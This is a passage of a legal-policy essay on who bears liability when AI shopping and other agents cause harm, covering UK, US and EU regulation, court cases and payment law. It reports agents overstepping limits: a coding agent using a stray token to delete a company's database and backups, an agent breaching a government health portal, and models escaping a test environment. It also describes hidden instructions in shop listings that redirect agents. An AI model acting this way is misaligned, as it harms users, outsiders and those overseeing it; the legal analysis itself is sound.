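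*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that autonomy is a design decision. Somebody selects the model, connects it to other software, gives it passwords and decides when it must ask for approval. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke PocketOS's safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion, and the cloud provider's platform did not require a second confirmation. People at PocketOS and the cloud provider could have prevented the loss without knowing what the agent would do.

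These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. A careful company may release a well-tested agent that causes a new kind of harm. Perhaps no one deserves blame for that, as with many accidents, but the law can still make the company pay. A harm may also have many small causes, such as a badly trained model, a missing check, a misleading page and a hurried approval. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF expects that errors spreading from one agent to another "may make it harder to establish responsibility". That is a problem of evidence and doesn't show that nobody was responsible.

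*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Maya could be blamed in this way because she clicked the approval button, even though the approval request gave her no way to discover that the night mode didn't exist.

### How regulators have answered

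Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does. Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as placing legal responsibility on the business that deploys the agent, not on the company that designed or trained the model. A business that breaks the law may have to compensate customers as well as pay a fine. The CMA expects businesses to fix faults promptly, especially when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. A shop that learns its refund agent is not following the returns policy but leaves it running is also at fault for the delay.

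Most of the guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, whereas Maya's agent is supposed to act for her. But she is also a customer of the business that provides it. A separate CMA policy paper considers a personal agent that negotiates offers, switches suppliers and makes purchases. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards it recommends include mandatory confirmation and accepting liability for the agent's actions. It is less clear how a court would treat such an agent. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of UK consumer law to these products "uncertain and untested".

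The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by British regulators of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of whoever deploys it. Three weeks earlier, the ICO had disclosed enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes an ICO director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", and notes that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. In a letter of 16 November, eight days before Muse launched in Britain, the DRCF (2026) told ministers what its members expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

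Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, compares agents to tools. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* also reports him saying that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson said companies had claimed that their systems escaped human control, but the records later showed that those systems had followed someone's instructions.

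The PocketOS case is a counterexample because the agent broke its written instructions. A useful audit trail must therefore record what the agent could access as well as what people told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits the software enforced. Ferguson's remarks are only one official's view, but the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

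In 2024 Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable for a product with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By that reasoning, the FTC would have a stronger case against a provider that promises Maya the best deal and secretly ranks by commission than against the developer of the underlying model.

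Whether a judge compares an agent to an employee or to a tool can affect the outcome in court. An employer is usually liable for an employee's mistakes at work, however careful the employer was. The owner of a tool is normally liable only for using it carelessly, and the maker only if the tool was defective. A provider that had tested its agent thoroughly would therefore have a better defence if the judge saw the agent as a tool. The CMA's comparison to an employee protects Maya better, because she can't easily find out how carefully a company tested its software.

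A California statute blocks one version of the responsibility-gap argument. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the AI itself. Defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the argument's second premise remains a question of fact.

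### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

A Canadian tribunal considered an early version of the argument in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite policy, and the airline refused the refund.

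Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another. Moffatt, the customer, won C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

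*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. The chatbot belonged to the seller, so there was no independent provider to share the blame. The case is closely comparable to one in which a shop's assistant invents a night mode. If Maya's own agent invents it, *Moffatt* supports a claim against the agent's provider, but not against the shop.

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) concerns the liability of a software vendor. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. PYMNTS reports that the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as the employers' agent, which would expose Workday to direct liability. The court did not find Workday liable, but its ruling suggests that a company that sells a shop its sales agent might also be liable to customers, at least where the software does work that the shop would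 otherwise do itself.

In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Moffatt, by contrast, relied on Air Canada's chatbot and lost money. Providers offer shopping agents for people to rely on, so a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" should protect them less than it protected OpenAI.

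### Dividing the loss in hard cases

Several companies may have contributed to one bad purchase. A sensible starting point is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents in the 1970s. The table applies this idea to six purchases. The answers are proposals, and a court could decide some of the cases differently.

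| What goes wrong | Who should pay first | Who else may have to contribute | What Maya may have to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent invents a feature | The merchant | The model developer, under its contract with the merchant | Nothing |
| Maya's agent invents a feature | The agent provider | The model developer, under its contract with the provider | Nothing |
| The agent picks B for a secret commission | The agent provider | The merchant, if it knew the commission was secret | Nothing |
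| A fraudulent listing fools the agent | The payment provider, if its refund rules apply | The platform, if it ignored warnings; the agent provider, if the agent missed obvious signs | Everything, if no refund rule applies and nobody was careless |
| The agent misreads an ambiguous request | The agent provider, if a quick question would have settled it | Usually nobody | The cost of a reasonable guess |
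| The agent pays more than Maya allowed | The payment provider, if it could see the limit; otherwise the agent provider | The merchant, if it also saw the limit | Any loss from a limit she never set |

In the case of the invented feature, Maya can return the machine within 14 days in Britain, but she may have to pay £40 to send back something that heavy. The shop described its product correctly, so the provider should cover that cost. If the model performed worse than its developer had promised, the provider can seek the money from the developer. But the provider can't send Maya to the developer, because contracts between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, points out.

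A user's claim may be weaker if she didn't pay for the agent. British law gives people fewer contractual rights over free services, although the rules against misleading commercial practices still apply. Apart from those rules, a provider that earns its money from commissions could have weaker duties to its users than one that charges them.

Compensation alone wouldn't stop a provider from taking secret commissions. Maya lost £30 when the agent chose B over A, while the provider earned £43. If courts ordered the provider to repay only buyers' losses, it would still make £13 on a sale like hers, even if every affected buyer sued and won. In agency law, a disloyal agent normally has to give up the whole secret profit, which would remove the gain in her case. But few users would ever discover the commission. If only one in 100 did, the penalty for each proven case would have to exceed £4,300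 to make cheating unprofitable. A regulator that can audit thousands of choices and fine the company is therefore more useful than individual claims.

It is unclear whether Maya could claim the £43 in Britain. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders did not owe those customers a duty of loyalty, because each side was pursuing its own interests in the sale. One customer still recovered the commission under a consumer credit law against unfair relationships. His lender had paid the dealer an undisclosed sum equal to 55% of the total charge for credit. A shop's own assistant resembles those dealers, but a provider that says its agent shops for the user has made a promise the dealers had not, so the ruling probably protects that provider less.

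The fraudulent listing is a harder case because the guilty party has usually disappeared. Suppose a fake shop uses invented reviews to sell a quiet machine for £290 and never delivers it. When the first agent buys from the shop, perhaps nobody could have known it was fake. But after 20 users complain, the agent's provider can block the shop for everyone at once, and the platform can remove the listing. The longer either company waits, the more of the later losses it should bear.

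The case for leaving some of the loss with the user is strongest when the request was ambiguous. If Maya asks for "something nice" for her nephew and gets a reasonable present that he dislikes, nobody else should pay. The answer changes when one short question would have avoided the problem. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated skipping a precaution as negligent when the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss, which is much the same comparison as in the earlier rule for approval requests. Suppose Maya asks for a "quiet" washing machine and the agent assumes she means the spin cycle. If there is a 30% chance that she means the wash cycle, and returning the wrong machine would cost her £40, the expected loss is £12. Answering a question would take time worth perhaps 20p to her, so the provider has been careless if its agent doesn't ask. By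 the same test, the provider should pay for the $31 eggs that an agent bought when a journalist had asked it only to find them.

### Payments that the user disputes

When a user disputes a purchase her agent made, the bank will first ask whether she authorised the payment. A payment is unauthorised if she did not agree to it, as when a thief copies her card, and the bank usually has to refund it. If she agreed to the payment, or to somebody making it for her, it is authorised even if the purchase was wrong. She then generally has to recover her money from the shop or the agent provider, unless another protection applies.

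In Britain, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and its record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. If Maya signed a £450 limit that the bank could see and her agent spent £600, these rules would favour her. If she had only saved her card in the agent's settings, the bank would have a stronger argument that she consented to whatever the agent bought.

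| What happens to Maya's money | How a British bank would probably see it | Where she can turn |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals her card details from the agent | Unauthorised | Her bank |
| The agent ignores a signed limit that the bank received | Probably unauthorised | Her bank |
| The agent buys a machine that doesn't fit | Authorised but mistaken | The shop, for a return; the provider, for the costs |
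| The shop never delivers | Authorised, but the shop broke the contract | The shop or her card company |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Open to dispute | Her bank first, then the provider |

British law also protects a payer who agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount. If the shop takes more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks. The £300 drone for Maya's nephew might qualify, because she usually spends about £25. The bank could reply that the agent accepted the exact price at the checkout. The refund would then depend on whether the agent's acceptance counts as hers, the same question of authority that arises in contract law.

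American law defines unauthorised use differently for credit and debit cards. It limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Credit card use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. An agent with Maya's permission to shop would often have apparent authority, and Maya benefits by receiving a washing machine, so the $50 limit may not apply to her purchase.

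Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's rules, a debit card payment doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the payer her card or access code, even if the payer exceeds her instructions, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If she lends her nephew her card for a $50 purchase and he spends $200, she bears the loss. An AI agent isn't a person, so it's unclear whether this rule applies to one. But if the agent is only her tool, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself, which would also leave her with the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, says that fraud in payments between individuals has already exposed gaps in the act, and that payments by agents may expose more.

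KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks were warning customers to be careful about what they let AI shopping assistants do. Customers can dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. But if they authorised the AI to buy and it misunderstood them, the banks say, they may have to pay the charge. This is a fair summary of how payment law usually works, but the banks gain if customers accept it. It also leaves out the agent provider, which may owe the customer compensation even when the bank doesn't.

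How a buyer pays can determine who bears the loss from a fake shop. If Maya pays £290 by credit card in Britain, her card company is jointly liable with the shop for a breach of contract, because the price is between £100 and £30,000. She may lose that protection if a wallet or other intermediary takes her payment and then pays the shop itself. If the agent sends a bank transfer, British rules on payment scams generally require banks to reimburse victims, up to £85,000. The regulator wrote those rules for cases where a fraudster deceives a person, but here the fraudster deceived the software. Refusing Maya a refund for that reason would make little sense, since she lost the money to fraud either way. An agent should still choose the payment method that protects her best unless she tells it otherwise, even if another method costs the shop or the provider less.

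### Harm to outsiders and the problem of intent

Maya can at least read her agent's settings, refuse an order or change providers, but people outside the transaction have none of these protections. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that this happened during a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

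The Australian public learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to disclose it. Hollingworth (2026) added in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI may not have caused all of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence in officials' emails and texts of delays and worries in Canberra. Slow disclosure is itself a failure of accountability, since officials can't limit the damage from a breach they don't know about.

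A person who knowingly broke into the portal could face prosecution. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says the same of American law, and adds that an agent may exceed its authority without malice, simply by pursuing its goal. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the question of accountability for two incidents disclosed earlier. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

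Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 why it is hard to say who committed the crime if nobody meant to enter the portal. He agreed that agents don't act independently of the people who create them. But the CFAA, the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, applies only to someone who gains access "intentionally". Software has no intent that the law recognises, and the people who started the task may have intended only health research. Ohm sees the same problem with civil claims under hacking laws.

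This narrower version of the responsibility gap is more convincing, because the law requires a state of mind that perhaps nobody had. If engineers kept running an agent after seeing it break into several systems, a jury might infer that they intended the next break-in, or at least accepted it. Australia's federal criminal code also requires intent for unauthorised access to restricted data, but it allows a court to attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Neither argument would help prosecutors much with a first, unexpected breach.

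Despite the gap in criminal law, the company can still face civil claims and regulatory action. A victim can claim that the company was negligent in giving the agent internet access without adequate limits, and negligence doesn't require intent. Regulators can examine an organisation's safeguards under data protection law. But an outsider has no contract with the company, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, which a small shop can absorb less easily than a government.

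The same thing could happen during a purchase. The retailer that sells machine C blocks AI agents. Suppose Maya's agent uses a security flaw in the site to get past the block and reads customers' orders while looking for the price. Maya asked for a quiet washing machine and had no reason to expect a break-in. The provider didn't ask for a break-in either, but it decided what the agent could attempt and could have made it stop when a site refused access. The provider should bear the retailer's losses.

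### Whether the user and the deployer can both have done it

In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the appeal judges treated the user as the one who entered Amazon's site and the agent as a tool. The CMA and the tribunal in *Moffatt* held the business behind the software responsible. A provider may be tempted to tell Amazon that Maya did the shopping and to tell Maya that the software made the mistake.

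The two positions are compatible because they concern different relationships. The judges were deciding who had accessed a computer for the purposes of a criminal statute, while the CMA was explaining what a business owes its customers. Neither position treats the software itself as something that can be held responsible. If Maya hires a van and drives it to a shop, she is the visitor, but the hire company is still responsible to her if the brakes fail. Likewise, Maya can be the buyer as far as the shop is concerned, while her provider is responsible to her for a false statement or a hidden commission.

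They fit together less well when the agent does something its user never requested. The judges' reasoning relied on a user who had directed the agent to shop on Amazon. It doesn't make a person who asks for health statistics the intruder in a government portal, or Maya the intruder in the retailer's database. Treating Maya as the actor in that case would blame the person with the least control, much as Elish feared.

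A workable rule would hold the user responsible for what she asked for and for what she could reasonably expect the agent to do to get it. The provider would be responsible for anything else the agent does, and for how well it carries out her request. For example, if Maya tells the agent to search a shop whose terms forbid agents, she may have to answer to the shop for breaking its terms. If the agent breaks through the shop's security on its own, the provider should be responsible. The rule needs a reliable record of the user's request, but the provider keeps that record and has the most to gain from describing the request broadly. If the record is missing or incomplete, a court should therefore presume that the user did not ask for the harmful step unless the provider proves that she did.

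## Whether existing law is enough

Such a presumption would be a new rule, although judges might reach a similar result by interpreting old ones. Regulators face the same choice between new rules and old ones throughout this subject. UK regulators and the FTC under its current leadership hold that consumer, competition, data protection and payments law already applies to AI agents and mainly needs enforcing. Some legal scholars reply that legislators wrote much of this law for a person who reads and deliberates, and that parts of it stop working when software does the shopping.

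### The case for enforcing the law as it stands

Many rules forbid a kind of conduct, whatever technology a company uses. If a provider promises Maya the best deal but secretly ranks machines by commission, it misleads her, whether an AI model or a clerk produces the ranking. The DRCF's October statement and Andrew Ferguson's comparison of agents to tools both build on this idea, as does the approach of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and prefers principles to detailed rules, so that companies can adapt as the technology changes.

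Detailed rules age quickly. An EU rule that took effect in June 2026 requires online sellers to offer a button for withdrawing from a contract. Even on its first day, the rule did not cover purchases made through commerce protocols, because these protocols have no buttons. A general duty to make withdrawal easy would have covered those purchases.

Regulators can also use existing law now. The CMA can fine a company for breaking consumer law without first going to court, and regulators often get companies to change their practices without fining them. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data.

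The case that existing law is enough is weaker where it is unclear how an old rule applies to an agent, and regulators accept that some risks are new. Ashurst notes that the DRCF's March 2026 paper separates risks that agents amplify from new ones such as "action bundling", in which an agent takes several legal and commercial steps in one flow that the user doesn't see. A regulator can apply the law to each step, but much of that law relies on the user having a chance to object between steps.

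### The case that the law was written for human shoppers

In The Regulatory Review, Bartholomew and Becher write that American consumer protection "assumes that a human is doing the shopping". Their argument has four steps:

1. Advertising law protects people from deceptive claims, disclosure law puts information in front of them, and trade mark law helps them identify who made a product.
2. Each of these laws works by improving the decision of a person who is deliberating.
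3. When an agent shops, there may be no such person.
4. These laws then have little to act on, and people who delegate lose protection.

The essay draws on *The End of Shopping*, a forthcoming article by the same two scholars. The article argues that an agent becomes part of the market's infrastructure when it decides which products to show, which sellers to favour and when to buy. A law focused on whether one shopper was deceived could miss such an agent's effect on every seller.

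Busch reaches a similar view of EU law, which he calls "human-centric", in a July 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. He made the same case in *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (2025). The 2026 paper is part of a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, and those companies would benefit from the legal certainty he recommends. But he also goes against Apple's interests by warning that an agent built into a device's operating system could become the only route to a consumer's purchases.

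The second step claims too much. A ban on unfair contract terms, for example, cancels a term whether or not the buyer read it, so it doesn't help anyone deliberate. The third step overlooks the moment when a person sets up the agent and chooses its limits. Busch suggests that consumer law should focus more on that moment and less on when a contract forms. The argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each rule.

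### Which rules still work

| Rule | What changes when an agent shops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false claims about products | Very little, since a false noise rating is false whoever reads it | Still works |
| Ban on unfair contract terms | Very little, since a court mainly examines the term itself | Still works |
| Competition law | The agent provider may hold the market power | Still works, though cases take years |
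| Duty to explain rankings | An agent gives one answer instead of a list | Probably works, but needs confirming |
| Freedom to make vague boasts | A model may believe a boast that people would discount | Needs reinterpreting |
| Trade mark law | The agent may identify a maker by a product code, or trust a copied name | Needs reinterpreting |
| EU ban on manipulative website design | The target may be the agent instead of a person | Fails to protect the agent |
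| Order and withdrawal buttons | An agent using a protocol sees neither | Fails on protocols, unclear on web pages |

The law allows advertisers to make vague boasts, such as "the world's best washing machine", because it expects people to ignore them, but AI models may not. In experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, one added sentence let a seller charge some models over 10% more, though most of the sentences made factual claims that a court could check rather than vague boasts. If empty praise has the same effect, courts will have to decide whether a boast that fools only software is still harmless. They could do so without new legislation by considering how the listing affects the buyers and agents that read it.

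**Trade marks.** A trade mark matters less to an agent that can look up a product code and read 200 reviews, but a seller can still misuse one, for example by putting a respected manufacturer's name in a hidden field so that agents pick the seller's own machine. In a similar American case, *Brookfield v. West Coast* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a video rental chain for using a rival's trade mark in metatags, hidden text that search engines read and visitors don't see. The court objected to the chain using the rival's reputation to divert customers, even if those customers later realised whose site they were on. Bartholomew and Becher are right that trade mark law depends on a human buyer, but courts have already extended it to text that only software reads.

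**Manipulation of agents.** Suppose a shop hides an instruction on its page telling agents to buy machine B. Under EU and British law on unfair practices, courts consider how a practice affects an "average consumer", who is reasonably observant. Maya's lawyer could argue that the hidden text changed her decision because she decided through her agent. The shop could reply that text can't mislead consumers who can't see it. American law fits this case better. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair even if it deceives nobody, as long as it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and the harm isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Small losses to many people can count as substantial harm.

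Pictures raise the same problem, because, as Busch describes, tiny changes that no human can see can alter how a model classifies an image. A photograph could look honest to Maya and to a judge and still deceive her agent. Busch ranks the lack of an EU rule protecting agents from manipulation among the three most urgent gaps. The other two concern the validity of contracts that agents make and the unsettled question of who may acknowledge that an order means the user has to pay.

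He is too optimistic about agents' resistance to countdown timers and similar tricks, which he treats as a plausible but unproven benefit. In the DECEPTICON experiments, the agents tested fell for false urgency at least twice as often as people did. The ban on manipulative design may therefore matter more when an agent shops than when a person does, even though the ban's wording fits that case least well.

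**Rules for particular industries.** EU law makes the organiser of a package holiday responsible for the whole trip. Suppose Maya's agent combines a flight from one site with a hotel from another, she approves both together, and the hotel then closes. Busch asks how terms such as "package" and "organiser" would apply to such purchases. If the agent's provider counts as the organiser, it may owe her a refund. Otherwise, she has two separate contracts and may have to pay for the flight even though she has nowhere to stay. Insurance law raises similar doubts about who counts as an intermediary.

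The table supports the regulators on most kinds of dishonesty and the scholars on most rules about screens. They disagree most sharply over conduct that existing law may cover, because a provider or shop can exploit the uncertainty until a court rules.

### Muse as a test in Britain

The UK launch of Muse on 24 November 2026 tested the regulators' position in practice. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) called it the first AI agent product from a big technology company to reach the country. No British statute deals specifically with personal AI agents, so the regulators could apply only general law.

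Eight days earlier, the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom had written to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI. In the letter, which the DRCF published, the regulators reported on their joint work and set out what they expect of companies that launch such agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Late engagement limits this approach. A company doesn't need permission from the CMA or the ICO before it launches an agent, so how much they can fix in advance depends on how early the company comes to them.

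Meta approached the CMA before the launch, and the two negotiated for several weeks. The CMA wanted Meta's terms to reflect people's statutory rights, match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also wanted the agent to work as Meta presents it. People should learn about the risks and limitations when they sign up, the CMA said, and get the right information while they use the agent. Meta changed its terms to make them fairer, and the CMA is still reviewing how Muse works.

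Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, reports that the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said Meta knew before the launch that the ICO expected it to ensure that people understand what Muse does with their data and have real control over it.

In a few weeks, general law produced better terms for every British user before any of them had to complain, and no new statute could have done that in time. But the public can't judge how much better the terms are. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out that the CMA neither named the clauses that changed nor formally approved Muse. Other providers therefore can't copy the improvements, and users can't tell whether the new terms would help them recover the cost of a mistaken purchase.

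The launch also left the conflict of interest unresolved. Radar Digital lists Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's and easyJet among Meta's British partners. Currys and Argos both sell washing machines, so Maya has good reason to ask whether a partner's machine is more likely to come first. The CMA's guidance calls for disclosing such links, but once Meta has disclosed them, general consumer law may allow it to earn money from the sale.

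The regulators have opened an online form where people can describe their experience of Muse and other agents. It should attract reports of wrong charges and failed returns, but a user won't know to report that her agent chose one product over another because of a commission. Regulators can't rely on complaints to find this kind of harm, so they would need to run audits like the one described earlier.

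Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, also notes that ministers have not published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. He argues that the norms for these services should not simply follow those for shopping, since mistakes often have more serious consequences. If Maya's agent buys the wrong machine, she can return it, but a mistake in a benefits claim could leave her without money for rent.

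### Where financial regulation begins

Many financial activities are illegal without the FCA's permission, which gives it a power that the CMA lacks. The FCA set out how this applies to agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on the day Muse launched. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need permission. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities that may need it. The table shows where Maya's agent might need permission.

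| What the agent does | Permission its provider may need |
|---|---|
| Compares washing machines | None |
| Reads her bank account to see what she can afford | Account information services |
| Starts a bank transfer to the shop | Payment services |
| Arranges a loan with interest to cover the £430 | Credit broking |
| Recommends an investment for the money she saves | Financial advice |

The same agent might do all five in an afternoon. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a product can become subject to regulation as it develops, for example when an app that only presented financial information gains the ability to act on it. A provider therefore has to check again whether its product is regulated each time it adds a feature.

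Regulation by the FCA would make a large difference to Maya. A regulated company must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. This comes closer to a duty of loyalty than anything in general consumer law. If her agent's provider needs permission to arrange the loan, it owes her this duty over the loan but not over the choice of washing machine. The duty would therefore not stop it from recommending B for the commission, even though it would have to take great care over how she borrows the money to buy it.

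The FCA also expects banks and other regulated firms to prepare for customers who use agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help. Albu reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create. The FCA didn't answer those questions. It plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but had set no date when it announced the plan. In the meantime, two banks could treat the same payment differently, and Maya might not learn her bank's approach until she disputes a charge.

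### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill would replace some of this uncertainty with new duties in the United States. He published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm DWT (2026). Senator Warner's office (2026) says the bill aims to give agents secure access to large platforms, make them act loyally and protect their users' data, and make them easy to replace with a rival.

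Senator Warner's draft bill applies to "custodial user agents", which people authorise to manage accounts and transactions for them. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* sets out the bill's main provisions, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the size threshold for platforms.

| Who | Main provisions of the June draft |
|---|---|
| Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers | Must give registered agents access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, with fees tied to cost, complexity and risk; must give rivals an interface equivalent to the one their own agent uses |
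| The same platforms, when they want to block an agent | May do so only if the agent is unregistered, repeatedly enables malicious activity, or has lost the user's consent |
| Agent providers | Must register with the FTC, act prudently and accept duties like a fiduciary's, which no contract can waive; may not self-deal against users' financial accounts |
| Agent providers, when they handle data and authority | May not use personal data for adverts, profiling or sale; may not pass authority to another agent without specific consent; must keep real-time records that users can review |
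| Government bodies | The FTC writes rules and runs the registry; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identifies technical standards |

Under these terms, Amazon could not have blocked a registered Muse at its sole discretion in its dispute with Meta. To object on security grounds, it would have needed evidence of repeated malicious activity. That requirement may be too strict, since a platform might have to admit a badly designed agent until it had done harm more than once. The registry would have to screen out such agents before they reached any shop.

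Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* explains that if an Amazon customer chose Alexa as her agent, the bill would require Amazon to make sure that Alexa served her interests, not Amazon's. Agents would also need to understand a consumer's interests, and consumers would need to understand what their agents do. The analysis concludes that these conditions are not yet in place. Even without them, a court could punish a secret commission, but it would struggle to decide whether an agent that took no payment had chosen prudently.

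The bill would solve only part of Maya's problem in choosing among the three machines. Its duty of loyalty should stop a secret £43 commission from deciding her purchase, although the specific ban on self-dealing mentions financial accounts and may not cover a payment from a seller. The retailer that sells machine C could keep blocking agents if it had fewer than 50 million American customers, as nearly every retailer does. An American in Maya's position would then get A, which is worth £30 more to her than B, but would miss out on C, which is worth another £20. The threshold makes sense because a small shop can't easily afford to build and secure a special interface.

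The bill's prospects are poor in the short term. If Congress does not pass it before the present session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and somebody would have to introduce it again. Senator Warner's office (2026) says he has been introducing a related bill, the ACCESS Act, since 2019, which would let people choose a trusted service to manage their social media settings. It has not become law. Even if Congress passed the AI AGENT Act next year, the FTC would still have to write the rules and build the registry.

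### What EU law would add

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Busch calls the wording vague and says its use against shopping agents is untested. A £30 loss on a washing machine probably isn't significant harm to Maya, though the national authority could point to the total loss across many users. The case for applying the ban is stronger when an assistant promotes a payday lender to someone in financial trouble, as some models did in tests by Wu and colleagues. Article 5 also separately bans systems that exploit a person's economic situation.

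Article 5 does little to protect the agent itself. A shop that hides an instruction in its listing may not be using an AI system, so the ban may not apply, however much harm the instruction does.

Since August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rule has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If Maya's agent telephones a small shop, the shopkeeper should learn that the caller is software. But the rule doesn't require the agent to tell Maya who pays its provider.

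From 9 December 2026, member states must also apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defective products, but not for a bad purchase. The directive may therefore help Maya if the agent's mistake floods her kitchen, but she needs another law if the agent buys a machine that is too wide.

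The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill more of the gaps. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarised Busch's early warning that the act risked being outdated from the start if it ignored agents. The Commission's November 2026 proposal does cover them. Because it would replace the directive on unfair practices, it is a natural place for a ban on manipulating agents. But the duty to acknowledge payment belongs to the Consumer Rights Directive, and the validity of contracts depends largely on national law, so new rules on unfair practices alone would leave two of Busch's three urgent gaps open.

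It will also take time. The EU took 22 months to turn its proposal for the Digital Services Act into law. At the same pace, the Digital Fairness Act would become law in September 2028 and apply a year later. By comparison, Muse gained 11 million users in the US and Canada in about its first two months.

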